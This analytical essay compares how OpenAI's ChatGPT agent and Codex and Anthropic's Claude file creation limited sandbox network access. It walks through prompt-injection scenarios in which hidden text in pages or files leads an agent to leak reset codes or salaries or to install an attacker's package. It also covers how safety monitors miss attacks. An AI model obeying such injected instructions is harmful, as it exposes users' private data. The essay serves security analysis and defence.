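Six weeks after OpenAI let Codex users choose their own network settings, it launched ChatGPT agent with one network rule for all users. Code in the agent's terminal could access the internet only to download images and certain datasets.

OpenAI made the agent by merging two earlier products. Operator, released in January 2025, used websites much as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Deep research, released two weeks later, searched the web and wrote long reports. In a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, members of the team said that Operator was poor at reading long articles, while deep research couldn't fill in forms or open articles that required a subscription. A colleague who analysed people's requests to Operator found that many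 needed both products, such as "Research this trip for me, then book it".

The combined agent launched on 17 July 2025 for paying subscribers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists a visual browser for websites designed for people, a text browser for reading pages quickly, a terminal, and connectors to apps such as Gmail and GitHub. The agent used them all from one virtual computer, so a program in the terminal could open a file the browser had downloaded, and the browser could then display the result. Isa Fulford, who worked on the agent, compared this to an ordinary computer, where every application can use the same files.

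### What an offline terminal would have cost

Fulford said a colleague had asked the agent to estimate OpenAI's value from information online. The agent built a financial model in a spreadsheet, wrote a summary and made slides of the results. Casey Chu, another team member, thought this had taken 28 minutes.

An offline terminal could handle much of this kind of work. Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet comparing rents and wages in twenty American cities. The text browser finds the government's wage statistics, and the visual browser selects the right year from a menu and downloads the file. A program in the terminal then does the calculations and saves the spreadsheet. The program doesn't need internet access, because the browser has already downloaded the data.

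The work becomes tedious if the government publishes a separate file for each city and year. Ten years of data would mean 200 files, and the agent would have to fetch each one through a browser. If the terminal had internet access, a few lines of code could download them all. The agent might also discover, when it runs the program, that the files identify occupations by number and that it needs another file to decode them. If the terminal is offline, the agent has to return to the browser to find that file. Similarly, an agent making slides may need to download pictures.

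For tasks like these, an internet connection mainly saves time. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with an offline terminal. It reported that the agent scored 45.5% on SpreadsheetBench, which tests editing realistic spreadsheets, compared with 20.0% for Microsoft's Copilot in Excel and 71.3% for people. These scores are good evidence that the agent was useful for spreadsheets, but editing a file it already has doesn't require internet access.

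OpenAI could also have left downloading to a separate tool, like the one ordinary ChatGPT had by January 2026. Such a tool would have met many of the agent's needs, but a program couldn't have called it in a loop to fetch 200 files.

### What the terminal could request

According to the agent's system card, OpenAI limited the terminal to GET requests that fetched either images or "certain datasets", such as widely used government data. The rule also allowed "associated information", which presumably covers material such as the file explaining the occupation numbers. OpenAI described this as one of several additional restrictions at launch, but did not name the others. It added, "We may revisit this in the future."

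ChatGPT agent's code could load only images, approved datasets and related information. This rule was much narrower than the GET option in Codex, which could let code load any public web page. OpenAI didn't publish a list of approved datasets or say whether images could come from any website. The source of an image matters because the request for it can carry private data in its address.

The visual browser had no such limit and could submit forms, send emails and buy things. OpenAI's first browsing tool, in 2023, could make only GET requests. A hidden instruction that failed in the terminal might still work in the visual browser. Davidad had made a similar objection in 2023, when OpenAI isolated Code Interpreter but let ChatGPT act through Zapier.

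One reasonable answer to this objection, which OpenAI did not give in the card, is that actions in a browser are slower than code and easier to supervise. To steal a document through a web form, the agent has to open the page, enter the text and press a button, which gives a person or a monitoring system a chance to notice. A program with an unrestricted connection could collect every file on the virtual computer and upload them in a second or two. Fulford said that deep research had been "read only", which limited how much data an attacker could extract. The terminal rule kept the agent's code close to read-only and left most actions to the browser.

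OpenAI listed the terminal restrictions only as a defence against prompt injection. In the Codex system card, it had also listed network isolation as a defence against harmful requests and the agent's own mistakes. The difference makes sense, because an agent with a browser can buy the wrong product or help a malicious user without running any code.

### The other safeguards

OpenAI relied on several other measures, most of which it had developed for Operator.

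| Safeguard | How it worked | What it was meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learned to ignore hidden instructions and refuse harmful tasks | Prompt injection and misuse |
| Monitors and filters | Automated systems looked for signs of an attack | Prompt injections, including those that fooled the model |
| Confirmations | The model asked the user before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase | Mistakes and actions requested by an attacker |
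| Watch mode | The agent paused on sensitive sites if the user became inactive or left the conversation | Harmful actions while nobody was watching |
| Memory switched off | The agent couldn't use what ChatGPT remembered about the user | Theft of those memories |

Chu described one monitor as "kind of like antivirus for your computer". It watched for suspicious activity, such as a visit to a strange website, and stopped the task if it found any. The team could update it quickly when a new attack appeared.

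OpenAI had good reason to add confirmations. Before Operator's launch, it tested the model without safeguards on 100 prompts like those it expected from users, for tasks such as making purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025). Eight were easy to reverse, but the others included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

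ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, and OpenAI said limitations of the test made this figure too low. Among the most serious actions, the rate was 100% for financial transactions and changes to permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

These tests measured how well the agent avoids mistakes, so they don't show how well confirmations work against an attacker. The model controls when a confirmation request appears, so a web page that can make it send somebody an email might also make it act as if the user had already agreed.

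Watch mode relies on the user paying attention rather than on the model prompting the user. It also conflicts with one of the agent's attractions, which Chu described as a new way of working in which "you ask the agent for a task and then you step away". Users can step away while the agent gathers public statistics, but have to stay while it works in a logged-in email account. The restriction is inconvenient, but it applies where a successful attack could do the most damage.

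OpenAI trained the agent to refuse high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, even when the user had asked for them. The agent refused 89% of these tasks, compared with 98% for the version of Operator that used OpenAI's o3 model, so the other safeguards had more of them to stop.

Switching off memory protected the information stored there even if the model failed to recognise an attack, because an attacker can't steal information that the agent can't reach. The same reasoning applies to connectors, and OpenAI advised users to disable any that a task didn't need. OpenAI said that even with all these measures, the agent's "overall risk profile is higher" than before, partly because more people could use it.

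### How often the model resisted hidden instructions

OpenAI published four results for prompt injection, three of which include comparisons to Operator. Operator launched with a model based on GPT-4o, and OpenAI later made a version based on o3. The figures are the share of attacks that each model resisted.

| Type of attack | ChatGPT agent | Operator 4o | Operator o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or attempts to steal data, text browser | 99.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
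| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent would have to fetch, visual browser | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The 99.5% comes from attacks that OpenAI generated artificially, and the 95% comes from situations testers had found while trying to break the system. OpenAI described the two tests of data theft as similar but did not say how many attacks any of the four tests contained. Testers look for weaknesses, so a score of 67% doesn't mean that a third of attacks on the web would succeed. But a determined attacker would look for weaknesses too, so the lower scores are more informative than the 99.5%.

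The two kinds of theft differ in how much the agent has to do. In the first, the user might have typed a passport number into the chat to book a flight, and a malicious page contains instructions to enter it in a form. In the second, the agent has to find the secret first. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives an example in which a user asks for a restaurant that suits a group's plans, and the agent checks the user's calendar and email. While researching restaurants, it reads a malicious comment with instructions to find a password reset code in Gmail and send it to another website.

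The model resisted the second kind less often, even though opening Gmail to find a reset code has nothing to do with choosing a restaurant. This is troubling for a product that combines a browser with connectors, because the attacker can target the whole inbox as well as whatever the user has mentioned.

The agent also did worse than Operator o3 on both kinds of theft, though it was newer and better at ignoring irrelevant instructions. The difference of two percentage points on the first kind could easily be chance, and even the eight-point difference on the second could be chance if each test contained only 100 attacks. OpenAI did not explain either result. Chu said in the interview that the model could be "a bit too overeager to complete your task", which might make it more willing to follow an instruction that seems to help.

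All the theft tests used the visual browser, so the terminal's GET rule would not have protected against those attacks. OpenAI noted that it had tested only the model's behaviour, without the rest of its defences, so the results do not show how often an attack would succeed against the finished product.

### Adding a second layer

Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts of the hardest kind. At the rate in the system card, the model resists 67 of them. If a second filter stops 90% of the remaining 33, about three get through.

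The 90% is only an illustration, as OpenAI didn't publish a figure for the agent's prompt injection monitor. It did report that Operator's monitor caught 99% of 77 attempts in a test, missing one borderline case. That monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, so it seldom interrupted ordinary work. But during development it had caught only 79%, and OpenAI raised this to 99% in a day after testers discovered new attacks. At 79%, about seven of the 33 attacks would get through. Developers can improve a monitor quickly, but it can miss many attacks before they know what to look for.

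The calculation also assumes that the two layers' failures are unrelated, so that the filter works as well against attacks that fool the model as it does against attacks in general. A filter that catches 90% of 100 attempts misses ten. Depending on how many of those ten fool the model, anywhere from none to ten could get through, compared with the original estimate of about three.

The model and the monitor may well miss the same attacks. Both have to recognise a malicious instruction, so one that looks like a normal step in the task could fool them both. If OpenAI trained them on similar examples, they could also share gaps. An attacker who can try repeatedly will keep changing the wording until something passes both. OpenAI acknowledged in the Operator card that many of its defences relied on machine learning models, and that making such models robust to attack was "still an open research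 problem".

The limited evidence from Operator is more encouraging, because the model and the monitor each made up for a failure of the other. OpenAI tested the model on 31 situations that had fooled earlier versions, and it still fell for 23% of them. OpenAI considered only one of these failures truly concerning, and the monitor caught it. In the larger test, the monitor missed one attempt, but the model did not fall for it. Both tests were small and built from attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

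Like the isolation in Codex, a fixed restriction can still work when the model and the monitor both fail. If an attack fools them and gets the agent to write a program that uploads the user's files in a POST request, the terminal rule blocks the upload. If the attack uses the browser instead, its success depends on whether the model asks for confirmation and whether the user is watching.

### Did OpenAI revisit the rule?

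OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change to the terminal rule while the agent was available. OpenAI's release notes for the product, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), have only two entries, one for the launch and one for the agent's arrival on Enterprise and Edu plans on 8 August 2025. Notes this brief could easily have left out a technical change.

Some later evidence suggests that the rule stayed in place. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, still listed a terminal with "limited network access" after the release of GPT-5.1. But the entry draws heavily on OpenAI's own documents and doesn't report a test of the terminal. It also lists access to chat history and stored memories, which suggests OpenAI may have reversed its decision to switch off memory.

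OpenAI eventually replaced the whole product. Its help page now states that ChatGPT agent is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July 2026, and it runs code with internet access, according to *ChatGPT Work*, a Chico State University support page.

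## The case for access to approved sites: Claude's file creation

When Anthropic launched file creation on 9 September 2025, code written by Claude could contact a short list of approved websites. OpenAI had let Codex users choose among several network settings and had set one narrow rule for ChatGPT agent's terminal. Anthropic wrote a single list for all users, and turning on file creation also turned on internet access.

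### Two earlier code tools

Claude could already run some code. Anthropic introduced an analysis tool on 24 October 2024 that ran JavaScript, the programming language built into web browsers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic introduces a new feature that lets it write data analysis* (2024). The tool's instructions, which Willison published as simonw (2024) in *The Analysis Tool Documentation*, describe "a JavaScript environment in the browser".

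Anthropic's *Introducing the analysis tool in Claude.ai* promoted the tool to people who needed exact answers from data. A sales team could upload worldwide figures and get an analysis for each country, and a finance team could turn its monthly accounts into a dashboard. The tool was less suited to producing finished documents. In a note added on 5 November 2025, Anthropic wrote that its newer code execution could do all the same analysis, produce downloadable spreadsheets and reports, and handle complex, multi-step jobs.

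Anthropic offered server-side code execution to developers before ordinary users. In May 2025 it began selling the tool as part of a set for building agents, as WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Boosts Claude 4 AI Agents with New Developer Toolkit* (2025) reported. Claude could run Python in a sandbox, and developers got 50 free hours a day before hourly charges began. In Anthropic's example, a project management agent combined code execution with a connection to Asana, a service for tracking a team's work.

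Anthropic's *Release notes* for the Claude app list the developer tool under 27 August, three months after its launch, and describe "a secure, sandboxed environment". That description doesn't settle whether the code could reach the internet, since Codex runs in a sandbox whether its user blocks every site or allows them all. The developer tool is therefore poor evidence on whether Anthropic, like OpenAI, started with isolation and loosened it later.

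### What Willison found inside the sandbox

The September launch was the first time people using the Claude app could run code of any kind in a container on Anthropic's servers. Willison began by asking Claude to describe its environment, then checked its answers against the output of the commands it had run.

Claude had an Ubuntu Linux container with 9 GB of memory and about 5 GB of disk space. It could run shell commands (typed instructions that control a Linux system), Python programs, and JavaScript programs, using Node.js to run the JavaScript outside a browser. It worked as "root", the account with full control of the system. Root access would be reckless on a shared server, but here it applied only to one temporary container.

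Claude's requests to ordinary websites failed. One of them, to Google, produced two responses. The first came from Envoy, a widely used proxy program, and accepted the connection, but the second refused the request. Most likely, the code could connect to the proxy, which then blocked the request.

Willison asked Claude "on a hunch" to install a Python package, and it worked. He later noticed that Anthropic had published the whole allowlist on its help page.

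The launch list had 11 domains, compared with 71 in Codex's preset. Two of the 11 belonged to Anthropic, one was github.com, and the other eight supplied packages for JavaScript and Python. Anthropic has added to the list slowly. PPC Land's October 2025 summary of the help page included two more domains, both for Ubuntu software. By late 2026 Anthropic had added three for the programming language Rust, bringing the total to 16.

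### What the connection was for

Anthropic's strongest argument for internet access was that Claude could install software as it needed it. Suppose a shop owner uploads a price list and asks for a sheet of labels with barcodes. If the container has no package for drawing barcodes, Claude can download one and finish the job. Without internet access, Claude would have to write its own barcode program or tell the shop owner that it couldn't help. Willison got around this limit in 2023 by uploading the package files himself, but the shop owner is unlikely to know what a package is and so wouldn't think to do that.

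On its help page, Anthropic gives two further reasons for access, to "pull in real-time data" and to "interact with web services". The standard list allows little of either. For example, a program can't get today's exchange rates from a central bank's website, because the site isn't on the list. These reasons are arguments for a longer list, which an organisation can now create by adding domains.

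Willison expected that Claude could get around the restriction by fetching a web page with its separate browsing tool and writing the contents to a file in the container. This would work for one exchange rate but would be tedious for ten years of daily rates in thirty currencies.

Most of the work Anthropic advertised didn't need an internet connection, because the user supplied the material. Its announcement suggested turning invoices into a spreadsheet, a PDF report into slides, and raw data into charts with written explanations. Willison's two larger tests were similar. In one, Claude drew a diagram of a 21.9 MB database he had uploaded. In the other, it recreated a published chart from a spreadsheet and a screenshot, and the difficulty was conveying that he wanted curved lines.

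Anthropic accepts this point in its advice to organisations. It writes that a team with the network off keeps Claude's "full code execution and file creation capabilities", including Excel models, presentations and data analysis. The same page describes Claude as "most powerful with network access enabled". The two statements are compatible if the software already in the container is enough for common requests and the connection helps with unusual ones. The page doesn't give figures for how often Claude needs a package that isn't already installed, which a customer would want to know before accepting the risk.

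Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* made a more general case for access in May 2026. It divided the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards had steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grew as agents gained ability and access. But agents were also becoming able to do the work of a person or a team, so not using them meant giving up more. Anthropic concluded that the balance "tips heavily toward adoption", provided it could make the products safe.

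If safeguards reduce the chance of a leak from one task in 1,000 to one in 10,000, but each leak exposes ten times as much data, the expected loss per task is unchanged. Whether access is worthwhile then depends on what it adds. The case for access is strong for an agent that can do a week of engineering work only when connected. It is weaker for a tool that can make most of its spreadsheets offline, though still reasonable for the shop owner whose labels need barcodes.

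### Two ways an attack could end

Anthropic ended its launch announcement by warning that the feature gave Claude internet access, which "may put your data at risk", and told users to "monitor chats closely". Willison thought the announcement buried the important news, since it didn't mention code execution and left internet access to the last line. However, a similar warning appeared beside the switch in the settings, so people saw it when deciding whether to turn the feature on.

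On the help page, Anthropic described two things that hidden instructions in a file or website could make Claude do. The first was to download and run untrusted code in the sandbox. For example, a user might ask Claude to summarise a supplier's brochure that contains hidden instructions to install a particular package "to read the tables correctly". The attacker has published this package on PyPI, where anyone can publish. The proxy allows the download because PyPI is an approved site. The attacker's code can then read any files in the container or use its processor for the attacker's own work.

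The second was to read sensitive data from a connected source and use the sandbox to send it out. Suppose the same user has linked Google Drive to Claude, and the brochure contains an instruction to look for a file of staff salaries. Claude reads the file through the connector, copies the salaries into a program and runs it in the sandbox to send them out. Combining the connector and the sandbox could therefore expose a company that had approved each separately.

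Anthropic points out that Claude can leak only what it can reach in the conversation, which means the prompt, the project's files and any active connections. If a user disconnects Google Drive before opening a stranger's brochure, Claude can't leak the salaries stored in Drive.

Underhill (2025) warned in *New Claude Feature Turns Into a Hacker’s Playground* that Claude could send documents and passwords for other software to "attacker-controlled servers". That overstates what the launch settings allowed. The proxy would have refused a request sent straight to an attacker's server, so the attacker needed some way to collect the data through an approved site. Willison was struck that Anthropic still warned of leaks after restricting the network so tightly. His best guess was that the company knew github.com offered many ways to get data out. One of Anthropic's own approved addresses later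 proved to be another way out, as Willison (2026) noted when the company discussed risks it had missed.

### Who should be watching?

Anthropic mainly advised users to watch Claude while it worked and stop it if it used or accessed data unexpectedly. Willison wrote that this smelled like "unfairly outsourcing the problem to Anthropic's users", but added that he was "not sure what more they can do!" Underhill quoted only the criticism, which makes Willison sound more certain than he was.

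The criticism is stronger for file creation than it would have been for Codex, whose users are mostly programmers who expect to read code before accepting it. Anthropic promoted file creation for projects that normally require programming expertise, so many of its users would lack that expertise. Willison could read the list of commands and tell whether Claude's account of them was true, but someone turning meeting notes into slides would probably learn very little from the list.

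The advice also clashed with Anthropic's announcement of the feature, in which users would supply the context and strategy while Claude "handles the technical implementation behind the scenes". A user who accepts that division of labour isn't watching the implementation. Even an attentive user may press stop too late, because a program can send a short document in less than a second.

Watching Claude work can still help when an attack takes several steps. If a user asks for slides about a holiday rota and Claude starts searching Google Drive for salaries, the user doesn't need technical knowledge to see that something is wrong. They can stop the task before Claude writes the program that sends the data. This works only if the user is watching at that moment and Claude describes the step honestly.

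Constantinescu (2025), in *Anthropic Claude's New File Feature Raises Security Red Flags*, reported the objection that people had to police their own use of the tool instead of getting stronger built-in protection. He suggested that home users avoid giving Claude personal or confidential information. That would work, but it rules out much of what the feature is for, such as the monthly budget tracker with income and expenses that Anthropic lists as a sample request.

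When a researcher reported a way to steal data through Claude's network access, Anthropic first responded with the advice to monitor Claude and stop it if it behaved unexpectedly. The company later accepted that such leaks were valid subjects for security reports and blamed a "process hiccup", according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*.

### The safeguards Anthropic added

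Besides asking users to be careful, Anthropic ran an automated classifier that looked for prompt injection and stopped the program if it found any. The company never shared a sandbox between users, so an attack on one person couldn't spread through the container to another person's files. It also limited how long a task could run, how long a container could last, and how much network capacity and storage the code could use.

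The time and capacity limits are a better defence against misuse of Anthropic's computers than against data theft. An attacker who wants to run a long calculation on those computers will run out of time. But a list of salaries is only a few kilobytes, and no practical cap on network traffic would stop an attacker from sending it out.

For individual subscribers, Anthropic also disabled public sharing of any conversation that included files made with the feature. At launch Willison could still share the text of his conversations, but not the files Claude had created, so he posted copies of some elsewhere. Anthropic didn't explain the restriction, but a public link to a conversation would have been another way for private or malicious files to reach strangers.

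Anthropic also let users review Claude's actions in the sandbox and designed Claude to summarise them in plain language. The summaries help people who can't read code, but if an attacker has misled Claude, it may mistake a theft for a routine step and describe it as one. The record of commands is more reliable but harder to understand.

Underhill called these measures "simply mitigations rather than complete protections", and Anthropic didn't claim otherwise. It said it had tested the feature's security and would keep testing it, and it encouraged organisations to judge the protections against their own requirements. But the help page has no figures for how many attacks the classifier catches or how many Claude resists unaided, so organisations had little evidence to judge by. OpenAI's scores for Codex and ChatGPT agent had serious gaps, but they gave customers some idea of where the models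 were weak.

Anthropic also released the feature in stages, starting with a preview on the Team and Enterprise plans, which are for organisations, and on Max, a more expensive individual plan. Pro subscribers and mobile users got it on 29 September. Early users had to find it under "Experimental" in their settings. That probably kept the first group small and fairly knowledgeable, which was a sensible but temporary protection.

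### A separate switch for the network

On 21 October 2025, six weeks after the launch, Anthropic made file creation generally available on paid plans "with network and egress controls". The controls partly answered Willison's question about what more the company could do.

During the preview, using file creation also meant giving Claude's code internet access. A law firm that wanted Claude to format contracts and needed no new packages had to accept the connection or do without the feature. With separate controls, the firm could use the sandbox with the network off. Codex had offered this choice since June.

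According to the current help page, owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can turn network access off, allow package managers only, allow package managers plus domains they choose, or allow almost every domain. The label "package managers" is slightly misleading because the approved list also includes GitHub, where people store and publish all kinds of files.

Anthropic's defaults changed considerably between the preview and late 2026.

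| Account | Preview, autumn 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | File creation off until the user switched it on; access to approved sites came with it | File creation on; network on, for packages from approved sources |
| Team | File creation on for the organisation, but each member had to switch it on | File creation on; network listed as off in one place and as package managers only in another |
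| New Enterprise | File creation off until an owner enabled it, and then each member had to switch it on | File creation on; network off |

The autumn 2025 entries come mainly from PPC Land, and the later ones from Anthropic. The individual accounts in the first column were on the Pro and Max plans, and Anthropic has since extended the feature to its Free and Ultra plans. The change for individuals may have come early, because an undated post on the security blog Botcrawl, written when the feature had reached all paid plans, already described it as automatically on for Pro and Max subscribers.

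The contradiction about Team accounts matters more than a typical documentation error because an owner who reads that network access is "disabled by default" may not check the setting, even though the organisation's code may be able to reach GitHub. Anyone responsible for a Team account should check the setting rather than rely on the documentation.

Code execution is now on by default for every type of customer in the table, but the network default varies. Network access starts off for new Enterprise customers, which may well have security staff, and on for free users, who have no administrator to review the decision. During the preview, which was only for paying customers, individual subscribers at least had to turn the feature on themselves, using a switch with a warning next to it.

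Anthropic doesn't explain this difference on the help page, but there are fair arguments for it. A large company's account may connect Claude to the records of thousands of customers, while an individual's conversation often contains nothing worth stealing. The company also has someone who can enable packages when employees ask for them, whereas an individual whose task failed might conclude that Claude couldn't do it. These arguments are reasonable for a task like the barcode labels, but much less so when someone has uploaded medical letters.

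### Starting with access off

Anthropic advises cautious organisations to begin with no network access and expand it in stages. In the first stage, they can still use all the preinstalled software. In the second, they enable package managers, which Anthropic says significantly expands what Claude can build. In the third, they add specific domains as the business needs them and keep track of what they have allowed.

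Anthropic gives the same reason for starting offline that OpenAI gave for Codex in May 2025: if an attacker finds a flaw in the sandbox or a prompt injection succeeds, disabled network access is "a final barrier" that keeps data from leaving Anthropic's infrastructure. Connectors still need a separate check.

Anthropic's advice to expand access as a team "builds confidence" is vague. Three months without a noticed leak would make most teams more confident, but a well-designed theft would go unnoticed. A list of the tasks that failed because Claude had no connection would be a more useful guide. The organisation would have a specific reason to enable package managers if Claude repeatedly lacked the same two packages, and no reason to change the setting if nothing failed.

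By 2026 Anthropic was relying less on people's vigilance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports the company's argument that safety depends on fixed limits on an agent's files, network and execution environment, and that permission prompts and the model's own safeguards aren't enough by themselves. Anthropic had revised some of its designs after failures, including leaks along permitted network routes. It also explained, in a passage Willison quoted, that passwords that never enter a sandbox can't leak from it, whoever or whatever tries to extract them.

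A newer feature, Personal Finance, applies a similar idea to individual users. In November 2026 Anthropic released a test version that lets some American subscribers link their bank accounts, credit cards and investments to Claude. After Claude has used those accounts in a conversation, it may no longer be able to run code or create Excel and PDF files there, according to the file creation help page. Anthropic doesn't explain why on that page, but the restriction can keep bank records away from any program with an internet connection, without the user having to monitor anything.

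## What users wanted that an offline sandbox could not do

OpenAI and Anthropic both justified internet access by what it let users do, and OpenAI added that Codex users had asked for the choice. Users clearly wanted more than an offline sandbox allowed, and some went to considerable trouble to get around its limits. But how well this demand explains the looser restrictions depends on what users were trying to do, because someone who needs a missing package doesn't necessarily need the whole internet.

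Users had four main needs. For each one, the table lists product changes that met it and the minimum network access the code would typically have needed.

| Need | Product changes that met it | Least access for the code |
|---|---|---|
| Packages missing from the container | Codex internet access (June 2025), Claude's file creation (September 2025), ChatGPT's package mirror (found in January 2026) | None if the provider installs the package in advance, otherwise an internal mirror |
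| Current data from the web | ChatGPT's download tool (found in January 2026) | None if a separate tool fetches the file |
| Tests that call outside services | Codex internet access (June 2025) | An allowlist of those services, often with POST requests |
| Actions on other systems | Plugins (March 2023), ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | None if a plugin, connector or browser takes the action |

### Missing packages

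The best evidence of demand concerns packages, because people spent their own time working around the lack of them. Willison was uploading package files by hand less than six weeks after OpenAI announced Code Interpreter. This was fiddly because packages often rely on other packages, and he had to supply any that the container lacked. He later uploaded the software for running two more programming languages, JavaScript and Lua. He still called Code Interpreter, which had no internet access, "by far the most exciting feature I've played with in ChatGPT".

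In *Code interpreter api*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer described being "kinda stuck on this for a few months" because the sandbox lacked three packages used in financial trading. The developer wanted the model to debug code that relied on them. One option was to rebuild a package from software the sandbox already had, which would have taken a lot of work.

A developer in another thread, *Code Interpreter Libraries*, complained more mildly that the sandbox had plenty of useful software for data and mathematics but was "just missing one or two things here and there". These gaps are hard to fill in advance because each user misses something different. OpenAI could add three trading packages to every container, but it couldn't sensibly add everything in the public registries.

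OpenAI could have met some requests without giving the sandbox internet access. In *Add gitpython and downloadable models to Code Interpreter?*, a user had found that two installed packages for analysing language didn't work because they first had to download extra files, one of which was only 13 MB. The user asked OpenAI to put the files in the container beforehand, along with a package for reading a code project's history. Someone replied that storage space might be the obstacle, and the user suggested that all the containers could share one copy.

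In July 2024 Nico Ritschel found a more convenient workaround, which Willison (2024) described on his blog. Ritschel built a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, that could bring in packages from PyPI. It used Actions, an approved feature that lets a custom GPT call an outside service and receive files in return. Willison hadn't thought this was possible. The code in the sandbox stayed offline, because ChatGPT itself collected the files and put them where the code could use them. Ritschel evidently wanted packages enough to build a tool for them, but Willison didn't say how many people used it.

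Demand alone probably doesn't explain when OpenAI let ChatGPT install packages, because users had wanted them all along. Willison showed the need in April 2023, but he didn't find built-in package installation in ChatGPT until January 2026, and he guessed that OpenAI had added it in the previous few months. Codex users waited only 18 days for internet access, perhaps partly because programmers need unusual packages more often than other people do.

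A user who complains about a missing package may also need internet access. In *For the new Canvas Run command, how/where does ChatGPT install necessary Python*, a user trying canvas, a ChatGPT editing window with its own way of running Python, wrote that the lack of libraries "is a big issue". The missing package was OpenAI's own, which programs use to contact OpenAI's models over the internet. Installing it would have removed the error message, but the program still couldn't have contacted a model from an offline sandbox.

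### The E2B plugin

In August 2023 the startup E2B offered ChatGPT users a plugin with a sandbox that could meet several of these needs. Tizkova said it was like the official Code Interpreter "but on steroids". The plugin could run any terminal command, supported nine programming languages and had internet access.

E2B was still looking for beta testers, so the plugin is evidence of what a startup expected people to want. Even if many people had used it, they might have come for its other features rather than for internet access. By January 2026 ChatGPT's own sandbox could run most of the same languages, but code running in it still had no internet access.

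### Current data from the web

People had a strong early interest in current information. In June 2023 Sam Altman reportedly said that plugins lacked product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted to keep using them. Rickard, in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, noted one exception, the browsing plugin. Willison (2023), in a short post of the same title about Rickard's article, similarly wrote that he used browsing and Code Interpreter every day but hadn't found a third-party plugin worth returning to. Altman's remark is second-hand evidence from a blog post about an event, and that post is no longer online.

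Browsing is enough for a user who wants a single fact, but a program that draws a chart needs the data in a file. The download tool that Willison found in 2026 could fetch that file without giving the code internet access, provided the file's URL had already appeared in the conversation.

This rule can hinder legitimate work. Suppose a weather service creates a file for whatever town and dates appear in the web address. A program that compares 50 towns has to construct 50 addresses, and the download tool would reject any that ChatGPT hadn't already opened. ChatGPT could try opening them first with its browsing tool. Willison got that tool to accept a simple address that ChatGPT had constructed, but a filter blocked a longer one containing earlier prompts. Opening 50 addresses this way would be tedious, and the filter might block some of them. The program could do the job easily if the sandbox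 allowed GET requests to that one weather service.

In mid-2026, OpenAI still advised people using ChatGPT's data analysis tool to upload any outside data or connect a source that held it. That works well for a company's sales figures, which are probably already in Google Drive, but it is less help to someone who doesn't yet know where the data is.

### Tests that call outside services

Programs that rely on an outside service are harder to test without a connection. Developers can sometimes use a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared replies. An online shop, for example, can test its checkout against an imitation payment service. But if the real service has since changed the format of its replies, only a test that contacts it will detect the change.

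Codex's internet setting met this need, though the code needs access only to the services that the tests call.

OpenAI now offers a similarly narrow arrangement to developers who run code in its containers through the API. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Shell*, these containers have no outgoing access by default. An administrator lists the domains the organisation may use, and the developer then names the ones a particular job needs. If the developer asks for a domain that isn't on the administrator's list, the request fails.

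The guide also describes a way to use services that require a password or key, which Codex's cloud tasks couldn't easily do. The model and its code receive only a placeholder, such as "$API_KEY", and separate software inserts the real key when a request goes to the approved domain. The model therefore can't reveal the key, but it can still misuse it. If a hidden instruction caused the model to send a payment service a request to refund every customer, the software would attach the real key to that request too.

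Some Codex users valued internet access. When the setting for it disappeared from their accounts in June 2025, one user in *Codex missing internet access controls* called it a "killer feature" and "the only reason I use Codex over other solutions". Another wrote that "loads of my workflows are broken now". They had come to depend on the setting in about three weeks. Neither explained what they used it for, so they may have been testing against outside services or just installing packages.

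### Actions on other systems

People also wanted ChatGPT to do things in other services, such as order groceries or send a message. OpenAI wrote in March 2023 that users had been asking for plugins since it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI first supported such tasks through plugins and later through ChatGPT agent's browser.

Neither approach requires the sandbox to have internet access. If a user wants to email a chart to a colleague, code can draw the chart offline and an email connector can send it. The connector may still send it to the wrong person, but giving the sandbox internet access as well wouldn't reduce that risk.

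The exception is a system that no connector supports. Suppose a small factory keeps its stock records in a database with its own web address, and a manager wants to correct a thousand entries. ChatGPT agent could make the changes through its browser, one page at a time. A program could make them much faster and would need access only to that database.

### How many people were asking?

On the day OpenAI announced plugins, Altman wrote that they had "been a heavily requested feature", according to a report in Gulf Times. This is weak evidence that users wanted the code sandbox connected to the internet, because he was referring to plugins in general and OpenAI announced the same day that Code Interpreter would be offline. His reported comment about product-market fit, less than three months later, also suggests that people don't always use what they ask for.

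Blockchain News' *Codex AI Now Available for ChatGPT Plus Users with Internet Access Control* (2025) reported that in June 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Codex internet access a "highly requested feature". The article paraphrases his Twitter post, so the wording may not be his. McKay also reported that developers had been requesting access since Codex launched, and a member of the Codex team had said on launch day that many people were already asking for it.

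These accounts agree, and there is little reason to doubt that some developers asked. But none of the accounts includes a number, and an executive announcing a feature has an obvious reason to call it popular.

The forum posts come from users themselves, but very few of them. The first complaint about the missing Codex setting received 12 likes. A post in *Codex Updates* summarising the June launch received five, and one person replied "Fantastic news!" These people followed the product closely enough to discuss its settings.

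Forum posts could overstate or understate the demand for network access. Someone who asks for a chart and gets it has no reason to post about network access, so complaints are overrepresented. But someone whose request fails may never learn that the cause was a missing package or a blocked connection, and so wouldn't know to ask for the package or for network access. A count of how often programs failed for these reasons would be much better evidence, and OpenAI is in a position to collect it.

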